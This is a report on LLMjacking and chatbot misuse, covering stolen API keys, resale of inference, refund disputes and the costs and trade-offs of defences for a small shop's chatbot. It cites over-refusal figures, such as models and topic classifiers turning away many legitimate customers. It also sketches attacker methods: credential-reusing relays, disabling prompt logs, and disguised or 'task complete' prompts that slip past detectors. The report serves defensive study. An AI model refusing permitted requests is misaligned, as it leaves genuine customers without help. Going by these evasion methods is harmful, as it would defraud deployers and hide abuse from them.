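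Part of the gap may exist because chatbot misuse is mixed in with ordinary conversations, while a stolen key causes an obvious spike on the invoice. But hidden losses as large as those from stolen keys are unlikely, because a support chatbot that gives short answers on a cheap model could not cost that much without an enormous rise in traffic.

Most of the larger figures come from Vercel, Sysdig, Unit 42's owner, CrowdStrike and Google, which all sell protection against attacks. Google also sells the models that attackers abuse. These companies see the worst cases, because victims of small thefts, such as $200, don't hire incident responders. Google and Unit 42 do not name the victims that lost nearly $1 million, so they could be describing the same attack.

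The evidence on who is attacked is even weaker. In ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*, the security company ESET said that large telecoms companies and banks in South Africa have become primary targets, but also that the practice is niche there and local data is limited. CrowdStrike found that Cost Harvesting, or denial of wallet, was the most common harmful outcome among the ATLAS techniques it observed over a year. That is surprising, since criminals can earn money from resale and seldom gain from the victim's bill itself. In CrowdStrike's case study, many of the requests looked like those of customers using resold access, so some of the cases it counted may also have been resale.

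The provider may also reduce a charge later, so the victim's final loss can be smaller than the bill. The amounts most victims eventually paid are not public.

### What the thief earns

Someone who resells stolen inference earns much less than the victim loses. If the reseller charges a fraction p of the provider's list price and the victim pays the full price, the victim loses

1 / p

dollars for every dollar of sales. Vercel gives 5–10% of list price as enough for a generous margin, which means that the victim loses $10 to $20 for each dollar the reseller takes in. Google's researchers have seen discounts of up to 97%, as LB.ua reports, and at that price the victim loses about $33.

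If the Vercel attacker was reselling the assistant's answers at those prices, 900,000 of them would have sold for about $240 to $480, which would have had to cover the household internet connections the attacker rented. The business makes sense only if the attacker can reuse the same software against many targets or if each request is worth more.

Flat-rate plans weaken the link between what the seller earns and what the victim loses. The service in Google's largest case sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. At almost $2 a call, a subscriber uses up $60 of inference in about 30 calls. The victim's loss of nearly $1 million equals the monthly fees of more than 16,000 subscribers. Google believes the service can make a profit only with stolen keys.

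Cheap access also encourages uses that nobody would pay full price for. About 95% of the prompts that Sysdig analysed in 2024 were for role play, with the model playing a fictional character. This entertainment was worth perhaps a few dollars to the buyers, but the victims paid for one of the most expensive models on the market.

Most of the money the victim loses goes to the provider, which bills the usual price for the computation it ran. The thief collects only a small amount from reselling access, so catching the thief would recover little of the loss. The victim's best hope is a refund from the provider.

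Sellers lose little when a victim cuts them off. According to LB.ua, some promise buyers free replacement credentials if a provider blocks the first account. The service in Google's largest case has announced several outages to its subscribers, probably because victims found the break-ins and revoked their keys. It continued with other keys, so the cost moved to other victims. Google expects criminals to prefer this trade to cryptojacking, secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers, which uses up a victim's resources slowly.

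### Who pays, and whether providers refund

The owner of a stolen key gets the bill. Unit 42 says that victims have "very little recourse" to recover the money and that the cost can bankrupt smaller businesses.

Providers have refunded some customers but not others. According to Maruccia, a Google representative said that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials under the company's "Shared Responsibility Model", and the Mexican developers said that Google had not offered to adjust their bill. OpenRouter, a gateway through which customers reach many companies' models, declined refunds over the $740,000 in the Railway attack. Google reimbursed two other customers after The Register named them in a story.

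Other customers have waited without a decision. *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* describes an organisation that had been asking Google for a refund for more than two months. The organisation's key dated from November 2018, before Gemini existed, and support staff kept asking for another five to seven business days. In *Unexpected Gemini API charges reported*, another victim asked for a billing review after Google's automated systems had flagged the activity as suspicious. That post lists similar cases of €54,000, more than $67,000 and $4,368.

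Forum posts overrepresent people who are still disputing their bills, since someone who gets a quick refund has little reason to post. Even so, the two refunds that followed press coverage are a poor basis for planning. A small company should assume it will have to pay whatever its provider allows an attacker to spend.

The argument for a refund depends partly on who could have stopped the loss. One of the Mexican developers argued that a jump from $180 a month to $82,000 in 48 hours is obvious abuse, and that a provider should halt or confirm such charges automatically. Google holds customers responsible for keeping their keys safe. Both are partly right, because the customer's mistake started the loss but only the provider sees the spending in time to stop it at $1,000. The provider's case is weakest when it raised the customer's limit itself or let an old key access a new and expensive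 service.

A deployer whose chatbot has written code for strangers probably has a weaker case for getting the charges waived than one whose key was stolen, because every request came from its own application with valid credentials. If a supplier runs the chatbot for a fixed fee, as business software companies often do, the supplier bears the extra cost until the contract allows it to charge more.

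The provider bears the loss when the account itself is fraudulent, because there is no legitimate customer to bill. Hackaday describes people who sign up to pay later and leave no valid payment method for when the bill arrives, or who pay a small amount with a temporary card, use as much as they can, and then reverse the payment. Application companies that offer free trials face the same risk, as Vo found, and still owe their own provider for the tokens.

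### Harms beyond the bill

Attackers can use up a victim's quota, the usage a provider allows in a given period. TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers* quotes Sysdig's 2024 warning that attackers who push usage to the limit can block the victim from using its own models. In a case from Google's 2026 report, an attacker registered a web domain that resembled one of the victim's internal addresses, routed the company's AI access through it to a resale business, and used up the account's quotas to serve paying customers.

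The victim's staff and customers bear this harm, and a refund does not undo it. The kitchenware shop's chatbot would stop answering once strangers used up its quota, and the shop would need people to answer questions about parcels. A company that runs its own model has no such quota, but an attack can still slow its service. In experiments, Zhou and colleagues' tool attack slowed other work on the same machines by about half.

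Providers sometimes suspend the victim's project. *Urgent Request for Remediation and Compensation Plan* describes a project that Google suspended because of activity consistent with hijacking. Google's notice suggested that someone had collected a published key or credential. The project was offline, and the victim was still asking for relief from $1,900 in charges. Suspension stops the loss, but it also stops every legitimate application that depends on the project.

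Finding the cause also takes time. The Maps customer in The Register's report said that finding what had triggered the charges was "not that simple", and they rose by thousands of dollars while he searched. Sysdig counts the people and technology needed to fight such attacks as a separate cost to the victim, but gives no amount.

Credentials that give access to a model often give access to other systems too. In one intrusion that Help Net Security describes, the attacker searched the victim's databases for administrators' passwords and sensitive columns, and carried out storage operations linked to data theft. Other attackers created hidden accounts so they could return. Morin (2026) warns in *LLMjacking* that people who buy stolen access may have other plans for the victim's systems, and that a compromised MCP server can give attackers access to internal files and databases. A large AI bill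 may therefore be the first visible sign of a wider break-in.

Data theft creates legal duties in addition to the bill for stolen compute. Under South Africa's data protection law, a company with reasonable grounds to believe that an unauthorised person has accessed personal information must notify the regulator and the people affected, as ESET's Allan Juma told ITWeb. Juma adds that the regulator can impose fines and that source code and reputation are also at stake. If the attacker only ran models, the company would probably not have to notify anyone, but it would first have to establish that the attacker did nothing else.

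Attackers can make it hard to establish what they used a stolen account for. Sysdig watched them switch off the log that records prompts and answers in Amazon's cloud. A separate log still recorded which model each request used, but not what the request contained. Without the log of prompts and answers, a victim can't show its provider, its customers or the police whether strangers used its account for role play, malware or processing stolen records.

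The missing log matters more because the requests appear to come from the victim. Sysdig traced one use of stolen credentials to a student at a Russian university who was working on a project about chatbots. Amazon restricts access to its services in Russia because of the war in Ukraine. The company that owned the credentials had not agreed to this use and would probably have a good defence if accused of breaking sanctions, but it would have to pay for that defence itself.

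## Which defences work, and at what cost

Few victims can count on a refund, so a deployer has to stop abuse before the bill arrives. The kitchenware shop first checks who sent a message to its chatbot, then what the message asks for. If the message passes both checks, the application's design limits what the sender can obtain, and caps limit how much the sender can cost the shop.

### Checking who is calling

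The simplest check counts requests from each internet address and blocks any address that sends too many. This stops a script running on one machine, but an attacker with n addresses can send n times the limit. With a limit of 10 requests a minute per address, 130 addresses would have been enough to reach the peak of the attack on Vercel's assistant, and Vercel warns that attackers obtain thousands of household addresses. A tighter limit soon blocks legitimate customers, because everyone in an office or on a mobile network may share one address.

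Requiring a login gives the deployer an account to suspend and deters casual visitors, including customers who only want to track a parcel, but it does little against relays. Hou and colleagues found that 298 of their 1,588 relay paths import and reuse saved credentials, while only 112 log in themselves. In one project, someone logs in once by hand, a browser extension copies the credentials into a shared pool, and the relay sends requests until they stop working.

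Any check that runs once per session has the same weakness. Let b be the attacker's cost of getting past the check once and m the number of calls that follow. The bypass then adds

b / m

to the cost of each call. Suppose b is one cent. Spread over 1,000 calls, it comes to a thousandth of a cent each. If the check runs on every call, m is 1 and the attacker pays the full cent each time. A reseller who charges 10% of the list price takes in about 0.05 cents for one of the half-cent answers from Vercel's assistant, so the business would lose money on every sale.

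Vercel argues that beating a check on every call isn't worth the cost, even when inference is expensive. That depends on how much it costs to beat each check, which Vercel does not give. At a 90% discount, a $2 agent call resells for 20 cents, so a reseller could pay one cent to beat the check and keep 19. Checking every request therefore protects a cheap chatbot much better than an expensive agent.

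Vercel's own check, BotID, runs in the visitor's browser without showing a puzzle. Vercel considers picture puzzles obsolete because AI models can solve them. *How to protect your AI endpoints with Vercel BotID* (Sabic, 2026) describes a 3,000% rise in traffic to the AI company Nous Research's chat app while inference stayed flat. In another incident, a new network of bots at first looked like legitimate traffic, and BotID took about ten minutes to reclassify and block it. At the peak rate of the attack on Vercel, a ten-minute delay would let through 13,000 requests, which would cost about $70 on Vercel's cheap model or $26,000 at $2 per request.

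Both accounts come from the company that sells the product, and neither includes the share of human visitors the product turns away. The arithmetic still holds for any vendor's check. BotID's basic level is free, while the more thorough level requires a paid plan and a fee for each check. By default, BotID also blocks legitimate automated visitors, such as an AI assistant sent by a customer to ask about a parcel, unless the deployer adds them to a list of exceptions.

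Caller checks ignore what a message asks for, so a person who types coding questions into the shop's chat window passes all of them. A thief with the shop's API key bypasses the checks by calling the model directly.

### Limits written into the prompt

The easiest scope check to add is a clear rule in the system prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured its effect by improving an unrestricted public prompt in the style of a well-designed one, for example by adding explicit limits. They built an application from each version on all four platforms, tested both versions for out-of-scope use, and repeated the procedure five times.

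The improved prompt cut the number of out-of-scope tasks by 5.3% to 80%, depending on the platform and model. One application on AgentBuilder went from carrying out 15 of 21 types of out-of-scope task to carrying out 3. The 5.3% would fit a fall from 19 types to 18. The same limits were much less effective on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku than on Baidu's Wenxin, so a deployer has to test a prompt on the model it will use, and again when the model changes. The experiment compared only one pair of prompts and did not measure refusals of legitimate tasks.

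Longer instructions also cost the deployer money with every message. On OpenAI's small 2024 model, 500 extra tokens of rules add about a fifth to the cost of answering the parcel question, before any discount for cached input.

Lei and colleagues tested two prompt additions that need no training. P-ground adds a reminder after the user's message that refers the model back to its system prompt. Q-ground tells the model to reduce the message to its shortest equivalent and answer that. This makes a school exercise disguised as a compliance audit easier to recognise. The table shows the percentage of English questions that each model refused.

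| Model | Legitimate, no remedy | Legitimate, Q-ground | Legitimate, P-ground | Disguised, no remedy | Disguised, Q-ground | Disguised, P-ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.4 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 37.1 | 85.4 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 15.4 | 11.4 | 13.8 | 24.0 | 73.3 | 96.8 |
| Phi-4 15B | 4.9 | 9.2 | 15.6 | 27.8 | 75.1 | 80.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 26.9 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 76.4 | 89.4 | 99.3 |
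| Gemma-3 27B | 26.3 | 7.3 | 62.9 | 18.2 | 19.5 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 63.4 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3 | 43.4 | 18.1 | 37.3 | 93.8 | 70.6 |

Llama-3.3 gained the most. With P-ground, it refused 85% of disguised questions and still answered more than 98% of legitimate ones. Lei and colleagues conclude that the remedies strengthen refusals without materially reducing helpfulness, but their figures contradict this for several models. With P-ground, Gemma-3 refused nearly two-thirds of legitimate questions. Mistral did well in English, but P-ground raised its refusals of legitimate questions from 25% to 70% in Chinese and from 33% to 81% in Hindi. A shop with customers in several languages therefore has to test in all of them.

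A false refusal can cost far more than the abuse it prevents. If a wrongly refused customer takes up $3 of an employee's time, that refusal costs as much as roughly 2,100 stolen coding answers on the small OpenAI model, at about 0.14 cents each. On a model 50 times as expensive, it costs as much as 42 stolen answers.

### A separate topic check

A deployer can also use a second, smaller model to check whether each message is on the application's subject, and pass only on-topic messages to the more expensive main model.

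Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built classifiers at Singapore's Government Technology Agency that judge whether a user's message fits an application's system prompt. Because a new application has no real conversations to learn from, they had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of a system prompt and a user message, half on topic and half off. They trained two small models on part of this set. Each takes about 0.03 seconds per message on a modest graphics processor.

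They report recall R, the share of off-topic messages caught, and precision P, the share of flagged messages that really were off topic. Because half the test messages were off topic, the false-refusal rate follows as

f = R · (1 − P) / P.

Far fewer than half of a real chatbot's messages are off topic. If the share is s, the proportion of all refusals that hit genuine customers is

(1 − s) · f / ((1 − s) · f + s · R).

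The table applies both formulas to the published figures, with s set at 5% for illustration because nobody has measured the real share. The results are approximate because Chua and colleagues rounded their figures.

| Check | Off-topic messages caught | Legitimate messages refused | Share of refusals that hit genuine customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, more accurate version | 99% | 1% | 16% |
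| Trained classifier, faster version | 95% | 1% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini as a separate judge | 99% | 5% | 50% |
| Instructions in GPT-4o's own prompt | 97% | 6% | 55% |
| Instructions in GPT-4o mini's own prompt | 91% | 16% | 77% |

With instructions alone, more than three-quarters of the people a small model turned away would be genuine customers. The classifiers look much better, but Chua and colleagues tested them on messages from the same generator that produced the training data, and real customers write differently. On three collections of harmful requests, each paired with a random system prompt, the more accurate version caught 74% to 83%, while the faster one caught 86% to 99%. Chua and colleagues did not test requests rewritten to suit the application's subject, which get past many of the models in OffTopicEval.

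*Fence* (2026) also trains small models on artificial data for one application, and reports better results than simple prompts to a large model. Its off-topic check covers the model's answer as well as the user's message. This helps against disguised requests, because a Python script is recognisable however the user justified asking for it. By then the deployer has paid for the answer, but the attacker doesn't receive it.

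### Training the model to refuse, or reading its internal activity

A deployer that runs its own model can modify it to refuse off-topic requests. Yunis, Huo and colleagues at IBM compared ways of doing this in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024). They trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, to accept some tasks and refuse others, then tested it on kinds of off-topic request that were not in the training.

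The tested defences include supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on correct answers to allowed requests and a fixed refusal for the rest, and preference training, which shows it a better and a worse reply to each request. Circuit breakers, a method from safety research, disrupt the model's internal representation of forbidden requests so that it can't produce a coherent answer. A probe leaves the model unchanged and adds a small classifier that reads its internal activity. In each table cell, the first figure is for a model restricted to language tasks such as summarising, and the second is for one restricted to maths and programming.

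| Method | Allowed requests refused | Unfamiliar off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% / 16% | 42% / 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% / 0% | 28% / 52% |
| Preference training | 1% / 1% | 54% / 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% / 16% | 79% / 96% |
| Probe | 19% / 4% | 91% / 93% |

Every trained method refused at least 95% of requests of the kinds it was trained on. Performance on unfamiliar kinds matters more, because a deployer cannot list everything that strangers will ask for. Supervised fine-tuning almost never refused a legitimate request but failed to refuse many unauthorised requests of unfamiliar kinds. It improved when trained on more varied examples of what to refuse. Circuit breakers held up better against adversarial prompts, but they kept the false refusals of the system prompt they started from, and small changes in the training settings could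 ruin them. Yunis and colleagues advise most deployers to start with fine-tuning or a probe. Some methods worked with as few as 128 training examples.

*PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) develops the probe idea further. It starts with 30 pairs of allowed and forbidden questions for one application, runs each pair through the model, and averages the differences in internal activity to get a direction that represents "outside the rules". It flags a new message if the model's activity points far enough in that direction. The signal weakened when an attack got the model to answer, but it remained clearly stronger than for ordinary questions.

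One study compared its own detector with six others on an assistant allowed to discuss only recipes, using small open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector | Legitimate questions flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 0% | 0.7% to 91% |
| Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 | 0% | 0% to 99% |
| DataSentinel | 37% to 40% | 3% to 39% |
| PVDetector | 0.3% to 2.7% | 0% to 0.3% |

ProtectAI and Prompt-Guard-2 did worst on attacks that pretend the assistant's own task is already complete. Both are trained to recognise the wording of attacks, so they miss attacks with unfamiliar wording. DataSentinel tended to mistake ordinary questions that contain an instruction for attacks, which would make it useless for a shop, where customers give instructions all the time.

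PVDetector's results need some caution. Wang and colleagues kept only legitimate questions that the model had already agreed to answer, so the false-alarm rate leaves out legitimate questions that the model itself refuses. They also built their attacks from off-topic questions that the model refused when asked plainly, and none of the attacks disguised the question as a recipe query. When they applied the direction from a travel planner to the recipe assistant, the detector missed up to 27% of one type of attack. The method does not work on a rented closed model, because customers cannot see the model's internal activity.

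Closely related topics remain hard to separate, such as refund calculations that a shop wants to allow and homework sums it wants to refuse. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a method that learns the normal pattern of a model's internal activity from in-scope examples alone and flags departures from it. The method was competitive with a strong existing one on several sets of related topics. On 150 narrow types of request, its performance fell sharply with the smaller of the two models tested, because many types produced nearly the same pattern.

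### Building the limit into the application

Every scope check so far estimates whether a message is allowed, so it will let through some unwanted messages and block some genuine ones. Ordinary code can enforce scope without estimating, as it does in the fixed workflows and formats that held up best in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Suppose the kitchenware shop uses the model only to sort each message into one of 20 categories, such as "late parcel" or "broken on arrival", and its code then displays a prepared reply. A visitor can still persuade the model to write a poem, but the poem matches none of the categories, so the code shows a standard message instead. The visitor never receives the poem, whatever the input, and a system prompt cannot guarantee that.

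A determined visitor could try to smuggle information out through the choice of category. One choice among 20 carries at most

log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits.

An 8,000-character Python script takes about 56,000 bits uncompressed. Extracting it would take about 13,000 messages, or a few thousand if the attacker compressed it well, which is too many for resale to be workable.

This defence makes the application less flexible. A customer whose problem fits none of the 20 categories gets an unhelpful reply and needs help from a person. The model also still reads each message, so an attacker can waste the operator's money with very long inputs unless the server limits their length.

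A smaller model reduces the value of each stolen answer, but it is usually easier to misuse. With Lei and colleagues' detailed prompts, the smallest models, such as Qwen-3 1.7B, refused 19% of plain off-topic questions and 1% of disguised ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku let through about 19 times as many plain off-topic questions as Opus 4.1, but if Haiku cost a fiftieth as much per answer, the deployer would lose less than half as much. False refusals also matter. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, refused 93% of disguised questions, but also 35% of legitimate ones.

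Tools need limits in code. If the email tool accepts only an order number and a choice of template, and the server sends the email to the address stored with that order, the model can't send phishing messages. The order lookup can also require a matching postcode before it returns anything. These limits are a little less convenient for customers, for example when they want a confirmation sent to a different address. Removing a tool that the application doesn't need doesn't inconvenience them.

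The server should also hold the system prompt, the choice of model and the conversation history, so that visitors cannot alter them.

### Caps, quotas, alerts and keys

Caps on output and on the number of steps limit the cost of one reply, and a quota limits how many replies one identity can get. A quota discourages resale only if new identities cost more than they yield. If an account allows q messages a day that cost the deployer c each, and a reseller charges a fraction p of list price, the account brings in

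p · q · c

a day. With 30 messages of 0.14 cents and a price of 10%, that is less than half a cent. Few people would bother to open accounts for that. With $2 agent calls, the same account earns $6 a day, and the deployer can expect a pool of them. A daily quota of 30 rarely troubles a shop's customers, but it would make a coding agent unusable.

Unit 42 recommends spending limits that also raise an alert when usage departs sharply from normal. An automatic stop is safer, because an alert shortens an attack only if somebody reads it and can stop the traffic, and a small shop has nobody on duty at night. The deployer should keep a running total of spending on its own server, since a provider's limit may react late, and some customers have seen theirs rise automatically. Unit 42 also advises companies to review every account that can change limits, because an intruder who controls such an account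 can remove the limits.

Most of these controls are inside the application, so they don't apply to a thief who has the key. Unit 42 suggests replacing long-lived keys with credentials that soon expire. At $125,000 an hour, the rate in Google's largest case, a credential that lasts 15 minutes still allows a loss of about $31,000, so it needs a spending limit as well. An intruder who still has access to the server can also collect the next credential. If the provider supports it, the deployer can restrict a key to requests from its own network, which makes a copied key useless to a relay. Developers then need extra setup to test from home.

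Some abuse will get past these defences. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang and colleagues argue that deployers should expect failures and record enough to notice them. Their warning signs include oversized requests, bursts of tool calls and repeated attempts to get round a refusal. This is a position paper, and they do not measure how much abuse such monitoring would catch. Monitoring also requires deployers to store customers' conversations, which they then have to protect.

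### When a cap shuts out customers

Suppose the kitchenware shop's chatbot answers 2,000 messages a day, which costs $0.69 on the small model, and the shop stops all inference once the day's bill reaches $5. If s is the normal spending per hour and a is what an attacker adds, a remaining budget B lasts

t = B / (s + a)

hours. At the peak rate of the attack on Vercel, requests the size of a parcel question would add $27 an hour and use up the $5 in about 11 minutes. The shop's loss is tiny, but no customer can use the chatbot until the next day. An attacker who only wants to harm the shop needs just $5 worth of requests, and can repeat the attack every morning.

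Raising the cap to $50 keeps the chatbot running for less than two hours and costs the shop ten times as much. It works better to reserve part of the budget for visitors who have entered a valid order number and postcode, so that a flood of anonymous requests can't use it. When the anonymous budget runs out, the chat window can switch to buttons and prepared answers, which need no inference.

Caps on single replies can also cut people off, for example when a complicated return needs more steps than the cap allows. The shop should check its longest genuine conversations before setting the caps.

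### A choice of measures for the kitchenware shop

Most of the shop's questions are about parcel tracking and returns, and neither needs free text. The shop can handle them with buttons and fields for the order number and postcode. If this covers 1,400 of the 2,000 daily questions, the other 600 go to the chatbot and cost about 21 cents a day.

If 5% of those 600 messages are misuse, such as coding questions, they cost about 4 cents a day. A separate classifier that wrongly refused 1% of legitimate messages would turn away nearly six customers a day. At $3 of staff time each, those refusals would cost $17 a day to save 4 cents. Even on a model 50 times as expensive, the misuse would cost only about $2 a day. The shop should therefore not buy a strict topic check to save money.

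The shop still has reason to keep the chatbot on topic, since a screenshot of it giving medical advice would be embarrassing. Clear limits in the system prompt are enough for that, provided the chatbot answers doubtful messages with the buttons and a way to reach a person, so that a wrongly flagged customer still gets help. Before launch, the shop should run 300 real past questions through the chatbot. If it refuses none, the true rate of false refusals is probably below 1%. The shop should repeat the test in every language its customers use, and again with P-ground before adopting it.

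| Measure | Setting | What genuine customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Bot check | On every chatbot message, with exceptions for known AI assistants | Some unusual browsers and new AI assistants fail it |
| Prompt, model and history | Kept on the server | Nothing |
| Tools | Lookup needs order number and postcode; emails use templates and the stored address; staff approve refunds | Refunds take longer |
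| Length of a reply | At most 5 steps and 1,000 output tokens per step | Very long answers stop early |
| Quota | 20 chatbot messages a day per visitor | Shared office addresses may reach it |
| Daily budget | $5 for anonymous visitors and $5 for those with a valid order | Buttons replace the chatbot when a budget runs out |
| Alert | At $1 a day | Nothing |
| Key | Used only for this chatbot, limited to one model and the shop's server, with a provider limit of $100 a month | The chatbot stops if the limit is reached |

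With these settings, the most expensive reply costs about half a cent, and one visitor can cost the shop at most 11 cents a day. Exhausting the anonymous budget would take about 900 maximum-length replies from 45 addresses, and every message would have to pass the bot check. Customers with an order could still use the chatbot if that happened. The shop would spend at most $10 a day, so reaching the provider's limit would take ten such days, each of which would trigger an alert.

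The alert may go off at Christmas, when genuine traffic rises, so somebody has to check the cause before shutting anything down. The figures also depend on the model's price. If the shop moved to a model that cost 50 times as much, ordinary chatbot questions would cost about $10 a day and use up both budgets. The shop would have to raise the budgets, and a single visitor could then cost it $5.60 a day.
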